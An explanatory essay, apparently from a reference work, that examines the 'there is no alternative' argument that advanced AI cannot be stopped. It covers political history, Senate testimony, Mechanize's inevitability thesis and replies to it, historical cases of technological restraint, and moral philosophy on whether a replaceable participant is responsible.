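# "There is no alternative" as an argument that advanced AI cannot be stopped

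## What does "there is no alternative" claim, and what does it do in a debate?

"There is no alternative", often shortened to TINA, is a slogan politicians use to present one policy as the only course open, which would make debating others pointless. It is most closely associated with Margaret Thatcher, Conservative prime minister of the United Kingdom from 1979 to 1990, and her free-market economic programme. The same argument now appears in disputes about artificial intelligence. Executives, investors and some legislators hold that somebody will build ever more capable AI whatever governments decide, that a company that stops will lose its place to another, or that rival countries will never agree to slow down. These claims lead easily to an inevitability argument, which holds that people should accept something, or take part in it, because it will happen whatever anyone does.

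### From Thatcher to Merkel

On 21 May 1980, a year into her first government, Thatcher addressed the Conservative Women's Conference in London. Oil prices had doubled in a year, inflation was high, and she wanted to hold down public spending and public-sector pay. She told the conference, "I believe people accept there's no real alternative." This is milder than the slogan "there is no alternative", which does not appear in the text of *Speech to Conservative Women's Conference*. Later in the speech she asked, "What's the alternative? To go on as we were before?" She answered that this would mean higher spending, which would bring more taxes and borrowing, higher interest rates, more inflation and more unemployment.

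This is a comparison, and a speaker who lists the drawbacks of another course concedes that it exists. Britain could have carried on as it was, but Thatcher argued that it would end up worse off. She compared her programme only with the policy of the Labour government she had defeated, although some of her own ministers wanted a gentler version of hers. One of them was Norman St John-Stevas, a leading "wet" (the nickname for Conservatives who thought her economics too harsh), who took to calling her "Tina".

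In 2010 Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, described her government's measures in the euro debt crisis as *alternativlos*, "without alternative", and a panel of language critics chose the term as Germany's "un-word of the year". In 2013 David Cameron revived Thatcher's slogan to defend British spending cuts. Opponents already had their own slogan, "another world is possible", which Susan George, a critic of globalization, coined in 2001.

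### Four claims in one phrase

When people say of AI that there is no alternative, they can mean at least four things, and they seldom specify which.

The most sweeping version is the impossibility claim, that nothing anyone does can prevent the outcome. Someone making this claim might say, "Whatever governments, companies and voters do, somebody will build machines that outthink us." The start-up Mechanize has published an essay defending a similar view. The claim often rests on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. To establish the claim, someone would have to show that every available course of action fails, including joint action by many countries. A single workable course would refute it. A long list of technologies that nobody stopped does not settle the matter unless somebody seriously tried to stop them.

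The replacement claim is about one party at a time, for example, "If OpenAI stopped training new models tomorrow, a competitor would build the same thing anyway." Evidence for or against it has to address who would step in, how soon, and whether their product would be as useful or as dangerous as the one it replaced. It also has to address whether rivals would speed up, slow down or carry on as before once the first company stopped.

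The coordination claim is that everyone could stop together, but nobody can get them to do it. A proponent might say that the United States and China would both be safer if both slowed down, but that neither will trust the other to keep its word. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued along these lines in January 2026. Assessing this claim requires evidence about motives and about verification, meaning how parties to an agreement can confirm that the others are keeping it. Past failures to agree are relevant but not decisive, because countries sometimes sign agreements they refused to sign a decade earlier.

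Thatcher made the comparative claim that other courses exist but all of them are worse. An AI version is "We could pause AI for ten years, but people would die of diseases that it would have helped to cure." Anyone who argues this way needs to estimate what would be lost under each option and to judge how much weight different people's losses should get, a judgement that no technical forecast can supply.

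Proving that each developer is replaceable does not prove that the outcome is unstoppable. Suppose five companies could each build some dangerous system, and each has an independent 50% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. If one company quits, the chance falls only to 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%, so the replacement claim is nearly true of each company. But if all five quit together, the chance is zero.

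The comparative claim is even harder to reconcile with the impossibility claim, because there is no point in weighing the downsides of a pause that cannot happen. A person may still hold both, keeping the comparison in case a pause turns out to be possible. Problems arise when a speaker shifts between claims. Asked whether AI is really unstoppable, he says only that rival powers find it hard to cooperate, which few would dispute, then goes back to talking as if nobody could do anything.

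### When it is a fallacy

TINA is a valid form of argument. If the only options are A, B and C, and both B and C are ruled out, then A must be the answer. People reason this way all the time. A pilot who has lost both engines and worked out that neither airport is within gliding range is right to say that there is no alternative to landing on the river.

The argument fails if the list of options is too short. Logicians call this a false dilemma when the speaker offers two options, rejects one and concludes that the other is right, without mentioning a third. The argument also fails, though this is harder to spot, if the speaker describes a choice as a fact. A landlord who tells a tenant that the rent is going up, as if he had no say in it, is describing his own decision. It therefore helps to ask who drew up the list, what reason they gave against each option, and whether any of the supposed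 facts are choices that someone in the debate is making. In 1980 Thatcher gave reasons against one rival programme but left out the milder ones that members of her own party favoured.

### What politicians gain by it, and what it costs them

*From ‘one right way’ to ‘one ruinous way’?* (Séville, 2016) explains what politicians gain by claiming that a plan is necessary instead of arguing that it is the best one. Séville, a German political scientist, follows the slogan "there is no alternative" through Thatcherism, the centre-left "Third Way" politics that came after it, and the handling of the euro crisis. She treats it as a strategy for getting unpalatable decisions through. It narrows the range of policies on offer and lowers what voters expect. It also shifts blame, since nobody can fault a minister for an unavoidable decision. Debate gets shorter too, because a question with only one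 answer seems to be a matter for experts, with little for ordinary voters to add. Séville finds this paternalistic, and odd alongside Thatcher's rhetoric of individual freedom.

The gain may not last, because leaders who keep insisting that they have no choice begin to look powerless, as if the International Monetary Fund or the European Commission were giving the orders, and voters with a grievance start looking outside the established parties. Séville notes that voters threw out 12 of 15 governments that carried out austerity in the euro crisis, though governments tend to lose elections in a slump whatever slogans they use. Germany provides better evidence. Séville argues in *Pitfalls of Discursive Depoliticisation in the Age of Populism* that Merkel's government explained the Greek bailout poorly and fell back on economic necessity and European obligations, which stirred up demands for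 open debate and more democratic participation. Many of the dissatisfied voters went to a new party called Alternative for Germany.

### The same move in AI debates

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines how US legislators and companies talk about AI in public. It covers six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages of one to six lines into themes and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it to serve American values.

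William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that the genie was "already out of the bottle" because anyone could read the algorithms and send the software across the world. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at an earlier hearing. Dally's reasons support the narrow conclusion that nobody can recall an algorithm once it is public. They don't show whether anybody can prevent the next, more capable model, because training one takes data centres full of specialised chips, many of them from Nvidia.

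Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, answered a policy proposal with a claim of inevitability. At the second hearing he took up the proposal to pause AI development, which two of that day's witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had endorsed in an open letter of 2023. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, and he compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules. In the passage that Leach quotes, he doesn't argue that a pause would be a bad policy. He offers a forecast instead, and he has unusual power to make it false. Leach reads him as giving up on any law that would slow or meaningfully shape AI. His words hardly support that reading, since he was complaining that the gold rush had too few law enforcers and presumably wanted more of them.

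Leach also points out that the industry's representatives seem to contradict themselves when they call AI unstoppable but say that anything beyond light regulation would stall it. The two claims conflict if they mean that nobody can stop AI anywhere, but not if they mean that regulation would stall American AI while other countries continued. Dally's talk of preserving the US lead fits the second reading. On that reading, they are making a replacement claim about countries, and the senators could have asked for evidence of how far behind the other countries were.

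Leach prints representative quotations but does not count how often people made such statements, so the study shows that the argument was present and that senators repeated it, but not how common it was. The description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry also looks too strong. Leach puts industry at ten of sixteen participants, but the paper's appendix lists 21 names, and only about half are labeled as currently in the tech industry.

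Essays by company leaders are a second source of evidence. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, with *Machines of Loving Grace* by Amodei, both from the autumn of 2024. Barkett reads both men as presenting artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, as the next stage of a history already under way. Altman traces that history from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an "Intelligence Age", and reduces decades of competing research programmes and investment decisions to three words, "deep learning worked". *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) reads Altman's essay in much the same way, pointing to his talk of "compounding" progress.

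The case against Amodei is weaker. When he writes of the place where humanity "was already headed", he means democracy and the rule of law, and he hedges: "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett also cautions that a close reading of two texts can't establish whether anybody believed them.

People who fear AI can also talk this way. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a comparison of competing narratives about AI and its risks, reports that each presents the technology's path as predetermined, which narrows policy discussion to extreme scenarios. In the Senate hearings, for example, Russell, who had signed the call for a pause, estimated the cash value of general AI at $14 quadrillion or more and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". He evidently did not think the pull irresistible, or he would not have signed, but a listener could easily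 have come away thinking that it was.

### Do people come to accept what they expect?

If inevitability talk works, it may be because people come to accept whatever they expect to happen. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested this in the week before the US presidential election of November 2000. They gave a short survey to 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university campus in California. The survey opened with a forecast from a supposed group of experts with an excellent record. The researchers varied this forecast from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. Participants then rated how desirable each presidency would be on a nine-point scale.

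Republicans liked both Bush and Gore more as each candidate's chances of winning rose. Democrats liked Gore less as his chances fell. They also liked Bush slightly more as his chances rose, but this effect just missed the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = .07). The 88 people without a party showed no effect, so people seem to adjust their wishes in this way only when they care about the result.

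A forecast of votes also tells people what their neighbours think, which alone might sway them. So for their second experiment, Kay and colleagues used a decision made by university officials. They told 203 Stanford students that tuition fees had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of changing. The change could be a rise or a cut, and very large or small. Students minded a large rise less when it seemed more likely, and valued a large cut less when it seemed unlikely. Small changes produced no such pattern. Other theories would have predicted the reverse, since people often want a thing more as it becomes harder to get, and dread a bad event more as it approaches.

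*Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), by Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, reports three field studies on how people respond when an expected change takes effect. One was preregistered, with its design and analysis fixed in advance. In San Francisco, Laurin asked residents about a ban on selling plastic water bottles. She surveyed 29 just before it took effect and 50 others the following week, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The second group viewed the ban more favourably. The samples were small and contained different people, so the other two studies are stronger evidence.

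The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes how Laurin surveyed Ontario smokers twice around the time of a new ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Smokers who answered the second survey after the ban took effect recalled having smoked less in those places than they had first reported, while those who answered it just before the ban did not revise their accounts. Laurin also followed a group of Americans through Donald Trump's first inauguration. Their attitudes to his presidency improved within three days of the inauguration, even among those who had wanted another candidate or thought he had performed badly on the day.

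These studies don't quite test TINA. Kay and colleagues told students that an outcome was at most 80% likely, never that it was unavoidable. Laurin studied actual changes that had already happened. Both measured attitudes, and a person can feel better about a tuition rise and still protest against it. No one seems to have run the obvious experiment on AI, which is to tell one group that advanced AI is bound to come, tell another that it depends on political decisions, and compare what they think of it.

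Polls give no sign that Americans are coming to accept AI. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites a May 2026 survey in which over 70% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Negative views of AI had risen from 34% to just over 50% in three years, while company leaders regularly described the technology as the next stage of history. Polls alone can't rule out that opinion would have soured even faster without such talk, but the pattern looks more like the German backlash than the case of the Stanford students.

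### Speakers who profit

Many of the people who call AI inevitable stand to make money if others believe them. Barkett acknowledges that talk of inevitability can support a company's valuation, and sociologists of technology have described how confident promises attract the investment and talent that help them come true. This is a good reason to check the claim, but it doesn't refute it, because whether a competitor would fill the gap that OpenAI left doesn't depend on who is making the claim.

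Self-interest also explains less than it seems to about why people say there is no alternative. Senators with no AI products to sell repeated the claim. When Axios spoke to executives at several frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, the executives saw AI as no more avoidable than the internet and were surprised to learn how much the public disliked it. Their belief sounds sincere, though self-interest can shape sincere beliefs too.

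A speaker's interest should count more heavily when the evidence is harder for others to check. Anyone can confirm that an algorithm is public, but outsiders will find it much harder to test a chief executive's claim that rivals are only six months behind, or that a foreign government would never accept a deal. Such claims deserve somewhat less weight, and predictions that speakers can themselves bring about deserve the least. When the head of an AI company predicts that somebody will build the next system, part of the evidence is the company's own plans, which its head could change.

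## Is advanced AI bound to be built?

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, believe that nobody can prevent this automation. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way by banning one technology or promoting another, but the water still reaches the valley floor. This is close to the strongest form of the impossibility claim, and they give reasons for it.

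### From the telephone to full automation

Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that two people made independently at almost the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found the same way to smelt aluminium with an electric current. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran the first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues argue that whole societies converge too. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials.

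They infer that a technology appears soon after its preconditions are met. For AI, they estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues argue that economic pressure also drives the development of advanced AI. They expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that merely assists them in almost every job, and countries that refuse it to fall far behind. For example, someone with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They accept that governments have held some technologies back. Countries could give up nuclear power, they argue, because coal and gas supplied electricity at a similar price, but nuclear weapons had no substitute and many countries built them.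 They conclude that governments may manage to delay or regulate a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages, but cannot forgo it.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence for the narrower claim that an invention doesn't depend on any one inventor. If Bell had taken up another trade, people would have had telephones at about the same time, because Gray was developing one too. But nobody was trying to stop either of them. The examples also include only things that somebody did invent, because ideas that nobody pursued leave no patents to count.

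Even very useful inventions can come late. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes that people had been weaving for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733.

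Barnett and colleagues list bans that failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press, Britain forbade exports of industrial machinery, and the US government tried in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption. In each case, one government or a few tried to hold back something that people elsewhere wanted and could make. These failures are a good reason to doubt that a ban by one country would work, but they are much weaker evidence against a ban that every capable country wanted.

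### Some day, soon, or in this form

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a more careful version, the "technological completion conjecture", years earlier in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

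The condition concerns research in general, so it is still met if one line of work is banned. Bostrom argues that progress elsewhere keeps making the neglected route easier, until even a tiny effort is enough. For instance, cheaper chips and better algorithms could eventually let a small laboratory do what now takes a giant data centre, and anyone enforcing a permanent ban on advanced AI would have to police more and more people. Bostrom does not claim to have proved the conjecture, and he describes two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though other research continued.

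People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean that it will exist some day, that it will exist soon, or that it will come in roughly its present form from its present makers. Bostrom's conjecture supports only the first of these claims, and so does Amodei's remark that AI was probably inevitable once the transistor existed. Bostrom leaves open when technologies arrive, in what order, and whether anybody uses them.

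Simultaneous invention also suggests that a technology will be built some day, at least if people are trying to build it, but it suggests "soon" only while many people keep trying. It is evidence against the claim that the present makers are necessary, since the telephone would have been invented without Bell and, by the same reasoning, advanced AI could be built without OpenAI. The examples are mixed on whether a technology must take a particular form. Hall and Héroult discovered the same process, but Barnett and colleagues themselves note that people wrote on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt and bamboo in China. They treat such differences as local detail. With AI, the details include who controls the system and whether it works alongside people or replaces them, and much of the public argument is about those questions.

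Even if advanced AI is bound to be built eventually, the date still matters. People pay doctors to postpone death even though everyone dies eventually. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI have slipped into treating any temporary delay as no delay at all. Mechanize's founders evidently care about timing, because their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If hiring engineers can bring the date forward, the date depends on people's choices.

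Even a technological determinist can reject Mechanize's conclusion. *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described determinist's reply to Mechanize, mainly defends the idea that technology shapes society, rather than the idea that nobody can choose which technology comes next. For example, societies that farmed with ploughs became more patriarchal than those that farmed with hoes, because ploughing rewards physical strength. The reply grants that people may be unable to stop automation but argues that how automation happens still matters. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died when India became independent.

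### The replies to Mechanize

Luke Drago also runs an AI start-up, though his is meant to help people compete with automation. His *Technocalvinism* takes its title from John Calvin's doctrine that God has already chosen whom to save, and accuses Mechanize of using fate to excuse a choice. Drago notes that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Historians often blame a lack of draught animals. Drago replies that a wheelbarrow needs none, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded them instead of harnessing them. So a society can understand a useful technology and leave it unused for centuries. However, the Spanish later brought carts, which is roughly what Mechanize would predict.

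Renewable energy is a better example. Governments subsidised wind and solar power when neither could compete with fossil fuels, manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they made more of it, and now both can compete. People changed the order in which technologies became useful, which Mechanize's founders say nobody can do. Drago wants to do the same for AI that assists workers. He doesn't claim that anybody could block full automation for good, so the two sides disagree less about whether it will eventually happen than their language suggests.

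Drago also calls Mechanize's position unfalsifiable, because if a technology isn't developed, its defenders can always say the technology's advantages can't have been decisive. The complaint is fair unless someone estimates those advantages without relying on whether the technology was developed.

Other critics stress that a few people and moments have shaped history far more than the rest. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and he may have prevented a nuclear war. In *human agency at stake*, the LessWrong user senyakk replies that such events affect when a technology takes off but not whether it does. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, and although almost two centuries passed before anyone used one in combat, navies did eventually adopt them. Petrov is an odd example for the critics because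 he may have prevented a war, not an invention. His example is more relevant to Bostrom's condition, since a full nuclear exchange is one of the few events that might end technological development.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the dispute to rival views of history. They argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about how technology changes, and that knowing how AI systems work cannot settle the matter. One of their examples is a long quarrel between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil holds that each technology levels off but its successor improves faster, so overall progress stays exponential. Modis replies that anything growing under competition runs into limits, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for endless exponential growth.

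It is hard to tell from early data whether growth is exponential or follows an S-curve. An S-curve of the form L/(1 + e⁻ᵏᵗ) is almost identical to the exponential Leᵏᵗ while t is well below zero, and the two separate only later. Modis's method has also failed. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

This is more relevant to whether advanced AI will be built soon than to whether it will be built some day, and Fisher and Severini probably overstate it. Rapid progress since they wrote in January 2025 is technical evidence that advanced AI is nearer than it seemed then. Their other conclusion has held up better. Anyone who believes that advanced AI is coming has a strong reason to build it first, so if it does become inevitable, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

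### Technologies that people have held back

The best-known pause in modern science lasted about seven months. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, for fear of making a dangerous microbe. The following February scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules, which still prohibited some experiments. Regulators relaxed the rules over the next few years as the work proved safer than many had feared. The biotechnology industry barely existed, so the temptation to continue was mostly scientific. As in AI, some of the researchers raised the alarm about their own field. But recombinant DNA researchers worked in a fairly small number of laboratories, many of which relied on public grants, and they had few investors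 or customers.

Restraint over human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, but thirty years later nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. Many countries forbid it. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, even though they have no explicit agreement against it, and that a scientist who edited babies' genes in China went to prison.

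Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but argue that it would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive edge. They have a point, since a government that cloned its best physicists would wait some 25 years for the first results, and many cloned animals die before or soon after birth. Few people have badly wanted to clone humans, so cloning is a poor guide to AI.

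Biological weapons tempted governments more than cloning did. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union, one of the two countries that mattered most, signed it and then ran a vast secret programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The convention had no inspections that might have exposed the work. Most governments nevertheless seem to have kept to the convention, perhaps partly because germs are hard to aim and can infect the side that releases them. This case is closer to AI than cloning is, because rival powers had to trust one another about research that looks much like civilian work.

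Scientists are now trying to stop the creation of mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could come in left-handed or right-handed versions, and life mostly uses one version of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the reversed versions, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, reports that 38 scientists warned that such organisms could endanger living things, and that researchers in other countries took up the subject. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists pushing to ban the research or at least restrict it heavily.

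In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who says almost everyone in the field agrees that making mirror life would be a very bad idea. Ireland adds that preventing it is harder than one might think. Individual mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, so scientists have to decide where useful chemistry should stop.

The campaign resembles the one against advanced AI in that a single careless laboratory might cause a catastrophe. But mirror bacteria have no customers, and it is too early to call the restraint a success. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that they could be developed in 10 to 30 years, so nobody has yet had to turn down the chance to make one.

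### Restraint when more was at stake

A defender of Mechanize can reply that AI is worth far more, commercially and militarily, than gene splicing was in 1974 or cloning is today. The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases where the temptation was larger and estimated what people gave up. The largest estimates in its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* are for geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, and for vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. Geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. The lack of infection trials for covid vaccines may have caused a one-time loss of a similar amount, as well as 100,000 to a million deaths.

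Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has largely prevented even small geoengineering experiments. Nobody ran a covid vaccine trial that deliberately infected participants until regulators had approved several vaccines by the ordinary route. The estimates of what these technologies would be worth are rough, but large enough to rule out the idea that people always adopt a technology that would be worth trillions.

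AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says the biggest reason to doubt its own examples is that little of the value might have gone to the people deciding whether to pursue them. A faster trial would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might have earned little more from it, and no company can charge everyone who benefits from cooler summers. AI companies can charge for what they make, so more of the value goes to the people who decide whether to build it.

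Nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues chose as their test case, offered an advantage that a government could keep for itself. By Maas's count, governments undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. That is remarkable restraint, given that nuclear weapons have no substitute. But the bomb was still built, and nine countries have it. Whether such restraint counts as success depends on how many exceptions the world can tolerate. AI Impacts notes that two nuclear power plants are perhaps twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

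Maas has gathered many other examples and puts the total at about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further study. For centuries, nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, dropped a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

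Some of the cases are doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car to drivers who found petrol engines more masculine, but heavy, short-range batteries seem at least as good an explanation. But he argues that the true number of cases may be higher than the list suggests, because people remember failures of arms control more readily than weapons that nobody built.

Maas does not think that this makes restraint easy for AI. Restraint has been easier when a technology took years of work before there was anything to sell, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged these features weak or absent in AI. American polls suggest that public dislike has grown since then, but companies still sell each model while they build the next, and no single institution controls the field.

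Grace questions whether dangerous AI is valuable. If a system would probably destroy its owners along with everyone else, it is worth no more to them than a useless machine, and they have no economic incentive to build it. She acknowledges that the people in charge may wrongly think it safe, or may care more about an early success than about later harm. How much they want to build it therefore depends partly on what they believe about the risk, and evidence can change those beliefs.

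Nobody has yet tried to stop such a valuable technology everywhere at once, so history can't show whether it is possible. There is much stronger evidence that people can delay a technology, and AI Impacts argues that one delay can lead to more. Nuclear plants seem to have become steadily cheaper as countries built more of them, until regulation and protest cut the number of new plants from about 1970 and builders lost the practice that would have lowered costs further. Delay may affect AI developers less because they can keep improving a model in private, but if they couldn't sell it, they would need someone else to pay for the next one.

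## If one developer stops, does another take its place?

An AI company that wants to stop may have to do it alone, unlike the biologists who together put off their experiments in 1974. Its managers may believe that the world would be safer if nobody built the next system and still decide to build it, because they expect a competitor to build it anyway. Whether they are right to do so depends on how likely the competitor is to build the system and how much harm its version would do.

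### What stopping prevents

Let H be the expected net harm (harm minus benefits) if a developer builds a system. Let p be the probability that someone else builds it if the developer abstains, and H′ the expected net harm if they do. The expected net harm is H if the developer builds the system and pH′ if it abstains, so abstaining prevents an expected net harm of H − pH′.

How much harm abstaining prevents depends on the replacement. Suppose, for illustration, that H is 10 and p is 0.9. If the competitor's system would be equally harmful, H′ is also 10 and abstaining prevents 10 − 9 = 1. If the competitor is more careless and H′ is 12, the result is 10 − 10.8 = −0.8, so abstaining makes things worse. If the competitor takes longer and safety research improves in the meantime, H′ might fall to 9, and abstaining would prevent 10 − 8.1 = 1.9.

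"It makes no difference" is therefore true only if p = 1 and H′ = H, or if a higher H′ happens to offset a lower p exactly. If an identical replacement is 90% likely, stopping still prevents a tenth of the expected harm, which is a lot when the harm is a catastrophe. "Stopping makes things worse" is true only if pH′ > H. With H at 10 and H′ at 12, p has to exceed 10/12, or about 83%. If the rival's system would be twice as harmful, anything over 50% is enough. Much of the argument therefore depends on H′, which a company has to estimate by judging how reckless its competitors are.

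An executive who expects his system to do more good than harm has a negative H and doesn't need the replacement claim. For everyone else, the formula is only as reliable as the estimates of H and p. H should include any extra harm caused by provoking a rival to hurry, and p is lower than it looks if abstaining encourages others to hold back.

### Beans, bullets and a chemist

Jonathan Glover, a British philosopher, responded to this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. Each bandit has plainly harmed someone. The next week they return to find a hundred plates of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit says he has harmed no one, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover answers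 that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one. By the same reasoning, a developer who raised everyone's risk of death by one in ten thousand could not call that negligible, because it would mean 800,000 expected deaths among eight billion people.

Glover's bean example addresses the excuse that a contribution is small, but not the excuse that someone else would make it anyway. If one bandit stays at home, every villager keeps a bean, unless a hundred-and-first bandit takes his place. For such cases, Glover considers a principle from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that the lie might come into the world, but not through him. This gives someone a reason to refuse even when replacement is certain (p = 1). As an absolute rule, though, it would have people allow any amount of harm as long as somebody else did it.

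Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot changed the outcome, so if an act is wrong only when it makes the outcome worse, neither person did anything wrong. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one on its own. The example fits frontier AI fairly well, since rival developers are already building it, not waiting for another to stop. If several companies together cause a disaster, none of them can excuse its part by saying that the others would have caused it anyway.

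Parfit did think replacement matters to what people should do next. In another of his examples, four people can save a hundred miners by standing on a platform to raise a lift. One of the four could instead save ten other people on his own, and a fifth person is ready to take his place on the platform. He should go, although his share of the hundred miners would be 25, because the miners will live either way. An engineer at an AI company can reason in the same way. If someone equally good and careful would take his job, little is lost if he leaves to work on something more useful. Replaceability can therefore just as well be a reason to leave, though people usually cite it as a reason to stay.

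In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams describes the hardest case for anyone who wants to refuse. George is a chemist with a family to support and poor job prospects. An older colleague offers to get him a post researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that if George turns it down, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research more zealously. Here p is 1 and H′ is greater than H, so refusing makes things worse.

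Williams accepts that taking the job would have better consequences, but he doesn't think this settles what George should do. He objects to utilitarianism because it makes people as responsible for what others do as for what they do themselves, and because it requires George to treat the convictions he has built his life around as just one more preference. He doesn't claim that such convictions always outweigh the consequences. In a companion example, a traveller can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting the twentieth himself, and Williams thinks he probably should.

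This is a better defence of an engineer who turns down a job than of a company board, because the people at risk from an AI system have little reason to care about its directors' integrity. The example also assumes that someone else would take the job if George refused it, though he has only the word of a colleague who is trying to fill the post.

### The race against a German bomb

The scientists who began work on the atomic bomb had good reason to think p was high. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with the refugee physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt of a new kind of bomb and of German interest in uranium. Many of those who later joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had fled Hitler.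 If Hitler had got the bomb first, H′ would have been enormous.

They guessed wrong. Early in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the research to civilians. The remaining physicists worked mainly on a reactor, and by the end of the war they had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had managed in December 1942.

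Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined only because he feared a German bomb. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had given up on building one, and he left, but hardly anyone else did. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that some colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. The project began because people feared Germany would get the bomb first, but by the time that fear proved unfounded, they had other reasons to continue.

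The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. This is fair evidence for the replacement claim, since it shows that the United States was not the only country able to build one, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the Americans had abstained. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. Stalin also put far more money and people into the work after Hiroshima. Without the Manhattan Project, the Soviet bomb would probably have come later, though nobody can say how much later. An estimate of p therefore needs a date. The chance that someone else would have had a bomb by 1945 was close to zero, while the chance by 1960 may have been high.

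### Anthropic's promise to pause

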